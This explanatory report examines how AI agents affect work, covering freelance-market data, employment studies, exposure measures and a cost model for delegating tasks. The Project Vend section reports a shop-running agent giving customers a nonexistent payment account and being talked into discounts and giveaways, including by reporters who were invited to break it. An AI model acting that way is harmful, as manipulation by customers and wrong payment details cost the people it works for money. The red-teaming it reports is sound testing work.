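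In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice system. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Interviewing is a good task for a language model because an interview follows a set list of topics and the recruiter can read the transcript before making a decision.

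The largest claims about office tasks in general come from Perplexity, which sells an agent called Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Computer with the company's search assistant, using pairs of sessions, one from each product, that began with almost the same request. Computer worked for 26 minutes per session and the search assistant for 33 seconds. The researchers estimate that a person would need 269 minutes to finish such a task with the search assistant and 36 minutes with Computer, a saving of 87%.

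PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that Perplexity would want this result, because Computer is its newer, paid product. The comparison also has a problem, because users chose which product to open, and two people who typed the same words may have wanted different things. A person who asks the search assistant about flights to Lisbon may want a rough idea of prices, while one who asks Computer may want an itinerary. The 269 minutes are an estimate of the work needed for the second kind of result, and the first person may never have intended to do that work.

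In November 2025, the freelance marketplace Upwork published results from a test of agents working alone and with help from its freelancers. The agents attempted more than 300 jobs that clients had posted for under $500. Upwork chose simple, clearly described jobs to give the agents a reasonable chance. An expert checked each attempt and wrote comments, and the agent tried again. On data science jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% alone and 93% after the comments. On sales and marketing jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate rose from 17% to 31%.

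The experts spent about 20 minutes on each round of comments. If an expert charged $60 an hour, each round would add $20 to the price, which is cheap for a $300 job but not for a $30 one. Upwork earns money by connecting clients with experts, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than the advice.

### An agent in charge of a shop

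In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent found suppliers, set prices, chose the stock and talked to customers, while people at Andon Labs moved the goods.

The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at making money. When one customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold many of them at a loss. It let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while it told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The shop ended the month with less money than it started with.

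In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and another agent as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive agent helped less. It was supposed to keep the shop from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

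Customers could still take advantage of the agent. When the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to break it, at Anthropic's invitation. Ordinary customers might have cost it less, but a real shop on the internet would attract some people who tried just as hard.

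The shop revealed a weakness that tests on single tasks miss. Each discount could seem reasonable in its own conversation, and the loss became obvious only when somebody added up the discounts. The shop had one manager and no comparison, so it can't be used to judge whether agents raise output.

### What has happened to freelance work?

AI's effects on demand for workers may appear sooner on freelance marketplaces than in ordinary employment, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* summarises an early study of 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, postings for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to postings for manual-intensive work.

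*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses a much longer data series. It covers 49,610 freelancers on Upwork and their 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang, both at the University of California, Los Angeles, scored each line of work by its exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could speed up. Translation scored highest, and audio production scored close to zero.

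They then compared changes in the number of contracts before and after ChatGPT's release. For freelancer *i* in quarter *q*, the model is

log(1 + contracts) = β₀ + ρ*E*ᵢ + λPost_q + θ(*E*ᵢ × Post_q) + error,

where *E* runs from 0 for unexposed work to 1 for the most exposed, and Post is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 and 0 before. The term λ captures changes that affected all freelancers, such as a weak economy, and θ captures the additional change for exposed work. Siddiq and Zhang estimate θ at −0.0725, a fall of about 7%. If the number of contracts in an unexposed line of work had stayed at 100, it would have fallen to 93 in translation. In the last four quarters, the fall was 9.6%.

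The researchers also examined which freelancers got the work. For each quarter, they predicted each person's contracts from four parts of the profile: self-description, credentials, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They measured a part's importance by how much it changed the prediction, averaged over every combination of the other parts. In the most exposed work, the importance of the first three fell by a combined 7.8%, while the importance of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients increasingly treat exposed work as a commodity, perhaps because they expect AI to make everyone's results more alike.

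The fall of 7.8% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the four parts must add up to the predicted number of contracts, so most of them will shrink when contracts fall. The rise in the importance of price is more informative because it goes against that trend, but the importance of price had already begun to shift before ChatGPT, by about a seventh of the later effect. The researchers had only one copy of each profile, from March 2026, and couldn't include people who had closed their accounts. If exposed freelancers were more likely to leave, the true fall in demand was larger.

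These are effects of generative AI since ChatGPT, which was a chatbot that couldn't act in other software when it was released, so they can't be attributed to agents. The larger fall in the final year coincides with the spread of agents, but more clients learning to use a chatbot could equally explain it.

OpenAI produced the most recent study, *Work at the Frontier*, with Upwork and published it on 10 November 2026. Both companies have a stake in the findings, because OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork earns fees from the contracts. The study emphasises that demand is shifting and that projects involving AI have larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures behind these findings, which run to April 2026. AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same kind of work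 and the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Hourly AI projects also took about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mainly for larger projects. A freelancer who gets $1,520 instead of $1,000 but works 50% longer earns barely more per hour. The budget and hours figures come from different contracts, so this is only a likely explanation. They also don't cover clients who stopped posting jobs because they could do the work with AI.

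There are signs that AI is reducing demand for freelancers. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business news article, collects figures from the freelance platform Upwork and from Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork's postings. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was clearly reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less. Vollna counted fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32% and translation down 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%.

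AI can't explain all of this, because a general decline on one site may also reflect its fees, its competitors or the economy. But the extra loss of beginners' jobs is what we would expect if clients now use AI to do small tasks themselves. The best agent in the Remote Labor Index's July 2026 ranking completed fewer than one in six freelance projects to a professional standard, but many clients probably don't need that standard. Somebody who would have paid $80 for a poster may prefer a worse one that costs almost nothing.

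New work is growing too, at lower prices. Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the average income from each fell by 13%. Total income from such work therefore rose by about 65%, but a freelancer needed more contracts to earn the same amount. More people may also be competing for the contracts. In a survey of 2,400 skilled American workers, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. However, the company benefits if people believe freelancing is growing, and its own postings fell over much of the same period.

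### Are employers hiring fewer people?

The strongest evidence of an effect on ordinary jobs concerns young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 supplied by ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab paid for the research. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. Pay changed little.

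The comparison adjusts for changes that affect a whole firm, so a bad year at one company doesn't count as an effect of AI. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks, rather than those where it mostly helps people do them. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

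The main objection is about timing. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut back. In 2026, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, argued that postings for exposed jobs were already falling in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Google has a commercial interest in AI, but the dates can be checked independently. The controls for each firm don't fully answer the objection, because a company under financial pressure may cancel new software projects, and the junior programming jobs that go with them, while still hiring elsewhere. Interest rates less easily explain why junior staff fared so much worse in jobs that AI can automate than in jobs where it assists workers.

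In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, even for workers who used AI a lot. They matched survey answers from about 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations with official records. Danish employers may have adopted AI differently from employers elsewhere, and a near-zero average could hide a loss among the youngest workers, who make up a small part of the workforce.

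Both studies mainly cover chatbots. The American records end in September 2025, when coding agents were a few months old and most office agents didn't exist, so neither result shows how agents have affected employment since.

Any effect on the workforce as a whole has been small so far. In *AI and the Job Market*, Lorica (2026) reviewed the evidence in August and concluded that AI was changing work faster than employment, with no sign of mass unemployment in broad measures. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) similarly argues that the early evidence doesn't show a simple pattern of replacement. One reason it gives is that lower costs can increase demand for a service, so an industry may need more workers even though each does more.

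Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), by Jeffrey Dixon, reports a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed American adults. About 3% had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, 6% had got a job that AI had created, and 9% had received a promotion connected with AI. Because the poll included only employed people, it missed those who had lost a job to AI and hadn't found another, as well as graduates still looking for a first job. These graduates are the group most likely to suffer if firms respond to AI by advertising fewer junior positions.

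## Which kinds of work can agents take on?

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a technology could do or speed up. A lawyer, for example, reads documents, drafts briefs, advises clients and argues in court. An agent that drafts briefs well could save the lawyer many hours but couldn't appear before a judge. In a report on the labour market, Anthropic (2026) counts teachers as less exposed to AI than people who can do their whole job remotely, because AI can help with homework but can't manage a classroom.

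### How researchers measure exposure

The standard estimate comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four researchers worked at OpenAI. The study uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built around one, would at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality.

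| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | The time can't be halved | Repairing faulty products, giving a demonstration in person |
| Direct exposure | A model alone could halve the time | Translating a text, editing code to a specification |
| Exposure with added software | A model alone couldn't halve the time, but software built around it could | Searching a firm's documents, booking a restaurant table |

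Human raters and GPT-4 applied these definitions separately. The human raters rated 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and 47% as exposed when they included tasks that required added software. GPT-4's figures were 14% and 56%.

The added tools therefore account for 32 to 42 percentage points, more than twice as much as the model alone. The raters had to imagine a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no facts from the past year. Added tools could give it longer documents, current information from the internet, a company's own data, and images. Today's agents come with much of this, although someone still has to connect them to a company's data.

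*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives a newer estimate that takes these changes into account. Seven open models rated how exposed 18,796 tasks are to a 2026 agent that can use a browser and ordinary office software with the worker's own access, but has no custom connections to company systems. The table shows average exposure, weighted by the number of US workers in each occupation.

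| What counts | GPT-4's 2023 ratings (%) | 2026 ratings (%) | 2026 ratings, adjusted to Claude usage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 14.6 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Direct exposure and exposure that needs more software | 55.7 | 39.1 | 34.1 |

Direct exposure probably rose in part because the agent already has tools that a 2023 model lacked. The total fell because the new raters were much less willing to count tasks that would need further software. They also had to split each task into parts and base the rating on the part that takes the most time. Among lawyers' tasks previously rated as needing added software, preparing legal briefs moved to direct exposure and presenting cases to judges and juries moved to no exposure.

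The estimates depend heavily on the raters' instructions. When Mouchel and colleagues gave the same seven models no background material and didn't ask them to split up the tasks, the estimated number of Americans in highly exposed occupations rose from 39 million to 69 million. The models are fairly small, so their ratings may understate what larger models can do.

### Why exposure is not automation

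If a worker spends 47% of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks and AI halves the time each one takes, the worker saves 9.4 of those 18.8 hours and still has a part in every task. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them.

A technically possible saving may also never happen. *The OECD AI exposure measure* notes that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) separates what AI can do, what the available tools support, what people use AI for, and what they delegate to agents. The gaps between these can be large. In the data that Mouchel and colleagues used, only 7.6% of tasks showed measurable use of Claude at work, although that measure leaves out rare uses and every task that GPT-4 had rated as unexposed. The new ratings also missed some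 real uses, placing 12% of the tasks with measurable Claude use in the "no exposure" group, mostly because AI can help with the paperwork in a task without halving the total time.

Adding tasks back up into jobs is also a problem, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) lists it among the main criticisms of these measures. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks may leave out unwritten skills and that some tasks can't start until others are finished. A job with half its tasks exposed may therefore change much less or much more than one would expect from that share.

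### When does it pay to delegate a task?

The break-even calculation for freelance projects left out the cost of checking the agent's work. An employer who includes it needs to know four things: the cost of the agent's attempt (*A*), the cost of checking it (*V*), the cost of having a person do the task (*H*), and the probability that the agent's work is acceptable (*p*). Assume for now that the check catches every failure and that a person then redoes the whole task. Trying the agent first costs, on average,

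*A* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

Giving the task straight to a person costs *H*. Delegating first is cheaper if *A* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*H* < *H*, which simplifies to

*A* + *V* < *pH*.

Suppose an attempt costs $150, a check costs $60 and a person would charge $600. To save money, the agent has to succeed more than 210 / 600 = 35% of the time. If it succeeds half the time, the average cost is $510, a saving of $90. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the average cost is $690, which is $90 more than hiring the person from the start.

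*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's paper on its test of office tasks, applies the same formula to 220 tasks. On average, a professional's work cost $361 per task, an expert's review cost $86, and a GPT-5 attempt cost less than a dollar. At those prices, using GPT-5 saves money if it succeeds more than about 24% of the time. Its success rate in the paper was 39%, which lowers the average cost to about $307. That makes GPT-5 1.18 times cheaper than a professional, compared with 474 times cheaper before counting reviews and failures. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5%, would have raised the average cost to about $402.

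Both models are old, but the review cost limits the savings from better ones too. If every piece of work still needs an $86 review, even a perfect agent can't reduce the cost below $86, about a quarter of the professional's price. This comparison slightly understates the agent's savings, because it leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's work.

After a failure, the employer can also try the agent again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, repeating until one succeeded would cost (*A* + *V*) / *p* on average. In the $600 example with a 50% success rate, that is $420 instead of $510. On METR's tasks, however, repeated attempts usually all succeeded or all failed, so a second attempt after a failure is often less likely to succeed than the first was.

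### Failures that nobody notices

Real checks miss things. Let *q* be the probability that a check catches a failure, and *L* the total loss if it doesn't, including the cost of putting things right later. The average cost of a failure is then

*F* = *qH* + (1 − *q*)*L*,

and delegating first pays if

*p* > 1 − (*H* − *A* − *V*) / *F*.

With the same costs as before, the agent needs these success rates:

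| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Check catches every failure | Check catches nine in ten | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| $3,000 | 35% | 54% | 78% |
| $10,000 | 35% | 75% | 93% |

In the first row, an unnoticed failure is no worse than having to redo the work, so it doesn't matter whether anyone notices. In the last row, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worth using only with a good check.

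A more expensive check can make delegation worthwhile at a lower success rate if it catches more failures. If the loss is $3,000, a $120 check that catches 90% of failures lowers the required success rate to 61%, compared with 78% for the $60 check that catches half. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice by making both the cost of checking and the chance of detecting a failure depend on the worker's effort. It also lets the worker and the institution value success and failure differently. For example, an employee who won't have to pay for a mistake may check less carefully than the employer would like.

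A check that is easy to run can also measure the wrong thing. When METR tested the now outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software issues, some of its code passed the automated tests, but none of the code that METR reviewed by hand was usable without changes.

The formula assumes that people never make unnoticed mistakes, which raises the success rate it requires of agents. If a person made an unnoticed $3,000 mistake in 5% of jobs, the required rate with the nine-in-ten check would fall from 54% to about 45%.

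### Sorting work by the delegation rule

The rule separates five kinds of work, although many jobs contain all of them.

| Kind of work | Effect on the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | *V* is small and *q* is high | A proof that a computer can verify |
| Costly to check | *V* is a large share of *H* | A research report with many sources |
| Dependent on unwritten context | *p* is low, or explaining the task adds to *A* | An article in a particular writer's style |
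| Tied to people or a place | *p* is close to zero for the main part of the task | Inspecting a building site |
| Legally someone's responsibility | A named person has to check, and *L* may be very large | Prescribing medicine |

In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) proposes sorting tasks by whether someone can measure the result, whereas the older idea is that machines take over routine work first. Mathematical research is far from routine, but a computer can check a proof. When a task is measurable, developers can also use the same check as a reward in training, which raises *p*.

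### Mathematics, where checking is nearly free

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The check costs very little and almost never passes a faulty proof, so the rule becomes roughly *A* < *pH*. If an attempt costs $1,000 and a mathematician would take a year to solve the problem, at a cost of $150,000, the agent breaks even by succeeding once in 150 attempts. Failed attempts use computing power but almost no human time, so a company can run thousands at once.

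In 2026, OpenAI used agents to study the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof.

Some answers are easy to check without special software. For example, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

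People still have to confirm that the formal statement given to the checker is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. A correct proof may also be hard to learn from. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argued that the real goal is understanding, and that solved problems are only a proxy for it. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its three human authors credited AI with the main ideas and described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

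Few office tasks have a check this good. The closest are probably those with a built-in test, such as matching payments to invoices or moving records between two systems without losing any. Even these tests cover only part of the job, since the totals can match when two invoices are in the wrong category.

### Work that is costly to check

For a report with many sources, a careful check can take a large share of the time needed to write it. GDPval's reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes judging work that takes a professional 404 minutes, and they didn't have to trace every fact to its source. If checking costs as much as doing the work, delegation can't save money however good the agent is. Eloundou and colleagues likewise wrote in 2023 that a model's usefulness to lawyers depends on whether they can trust it without going back to the original documents.

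Agents can make their own work easier to check. An agent that cites the page and sentence behind each claim saves the reader a search, and a spreadsheet with visible formulas is quicker to audit than one with only the results. For large batches, an employer can check a sample. Reading 20 of 200 product descriptions cuts checking time by 90%, but most isolated mistakes will get through, so sampling suits work where a single mistake does little harm.

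### Work that depends on unwritten context

GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. It covers 35 occupations, chosen using a survey that asked more than 1,500 workers which duties they would like AI to take over. One duty reporters named was checking facts against different sources. GDPval's reporter task is to edit an article using sources that someone has already assembled. JobBench's reporter task provides water-quality data, official guidance and health records from different years, and the agent has to work out which towns exceeded the limits.

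The files in these tasks can contradict one another, and a grader gives credit for a conclusion only if every step behind it is right. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9% in the spring of 2026. Newer models would probably do better, but the agents had all the files they needed, whereas in an office some context exists only in a colleague's memory.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) shows how much of this context a job can require. An Epoch AI researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for the newsletter, using data and earlier articles as a guide. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, the draft still had so many small faults that the researcher preferred to start again. Stronger models have come out since, but explaining what the researcher wants would still take time.

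The time a manager spends explaining a task counts as part of *A*. If explaining the $600 task takes $200 worth of the manager's time, the required success rate rises from 35% to 68%. If the manager can write one explanation and use it for ten similar tasks, it adds only $20 to each, and the required rate falls to 38%. Repeated work is therefore better suited to delegation than a one-off task of the same difficulty.

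### Work tied to people or a place

Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including stonemasons, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. An agent without a body can't do this work.

Many tasks in less physical jobs also require someone to be present. GPT-4 had rated explaining a blood test to a patient as directly exposed, probably because a model can write a good explanation. The 2026 ratings moved that task to no exposure, along with announcing flight delays and checking building work on site. In the version adjusted to Claude usage, the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05.

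Agents can still do the desk work around such tasks. For example, critical care nurses have to document patients' medical histories, and people use Claude for this, according to Anthropic's data, although the task's adjusted 2026 score is low. The Stanford SALT Lab, which surveyed workers about what they want agents to do, suggests that the most important human skills may shift from processing information to dealing with people and organising work.

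### Work that is legally someone's responsibility

Some tasks need an accountable person however well an agent performs. Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters the example of an allergist prescribing medicine. A model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription and case notes, but a doctor has to make the final decision. The researchers still rated the task as exposed to a model with added software, because a good draft could halve the doctor's time.

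For the doctor, a serious mistake is much worse than having to redo the work, because it can harm a patient and end a career. The agent therefore needs a success rate close to 100% unless the check on its work is very good.

These limits come from law and custom, so a legislature or professional body could relax them even if AI doesn't improve, or tighten them after a serious accident.

### Will agents absorb most remote work?

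Some people expect agents to take over remote work in general, because almost all of it happens on a computer and agents are improving at most of the skills it needs. Results on the Remote Labor Index support this view. Agents completed 2.5% of its freelance projects in October 2025 and 15.8% by July 2026, although part of the increase came from larger budgets and better harnesses.

A weakness in one skill may only delay when agents can take on a kind of work. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's main tasks, but were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that rate, time horizons on visual tasks would take about three years to reach the level already seen on the main tasks. The Epoch researcher gave even odds that an agent could publish an article on two websites without help by mid-2028,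 and write one to the newsletter's standard by late 2028 or early 2029. These dates are one person's judgement about three tasks, and they assume that progress continues.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the value of agents to concentrate in a few fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a more expensive successor. The paper's benchmark therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity, and excludes others, such as government and real estate. The delegation rule supports the paper's argument, because the most an agent can save on a task is *H* − *A* − *V*. Spending $150 on an attempt makes sense for a $5,000 chip-design problem but not for a $100 poster.

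Developers also have a financial reason to concentrate on such fields. According to Epoch AI, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs with a median of about $70,000. Multiplying the number of jobs by the median salary puts total wages in software engineering at about nine times those in writing.

GDPx can't show that value will stay concentrated, because SemiAnalysis chose the fields before testing any models. The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 19.3%, partly because safety filters block some tasks, so agents are still far from doing most of the work in those fields. If cheaper models can make the poster for a dollar, agents can take on cheap work too. Even if SemiAnalysis is right about where the most expensive models will earn their money, it may be wrong about which tasks people will stop doing.

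### How the remaining tasks limit the gain

A third group doubts that even broad automation of tasks would transform output quickly, because people still have to do the rest. Suppose agents take over tasks that fill 80% of a job. In a 40-hour week, the worker still has eight hours of other tasks for each week's worth of output. Even if the agents work instantly and need no checking, the worker can produce at most five times as much. In general, if agents take over a share *a* of the time and each hour of that work still needs *c* hours of a person's attention, output rises by a factor of

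1 / (1 − *a* + *ac*).

GDPval's reviews took about 27% as long as the work itself. With *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.27, output rises by a factor of about 2.4.

| Share of the job that agents do | Maximum gain with no checking | Gain if checking takes 27% of the original time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 5.0 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.6 times |

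The best evidence for this view is that agents work fast but save people little time. In the GDPval analysis, GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but professionals who tried it first completed the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. Similarly, Anthropic's large increase in code per engineer doesn't mean that its research increased as much.

The calculation assumes that the remaining tasks stay the same and that people have to do them. Epoch AI's researcher uses the organisation's podcasts as an example of how tasks might change. The organisation used to prepare for them by writing questions in advance. If AI gets better at that, the hard part will be understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The researcher thinks work can keep shifting in this way for a surprisingly long time, but that "the last bottlenecks will eventually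 fall".

The table shows why the timing matters so much. Without checking, raising the share of a job that agents do from 80% to 90% doubles the maximum gain, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the gain by ten. If every result still needs the same review, the step from 90% to 99% raises output by only about a quarter. Anyone who expects agents to transform remote work therefore has to expect that checking will take much less effort or that people will accept unchecked work.
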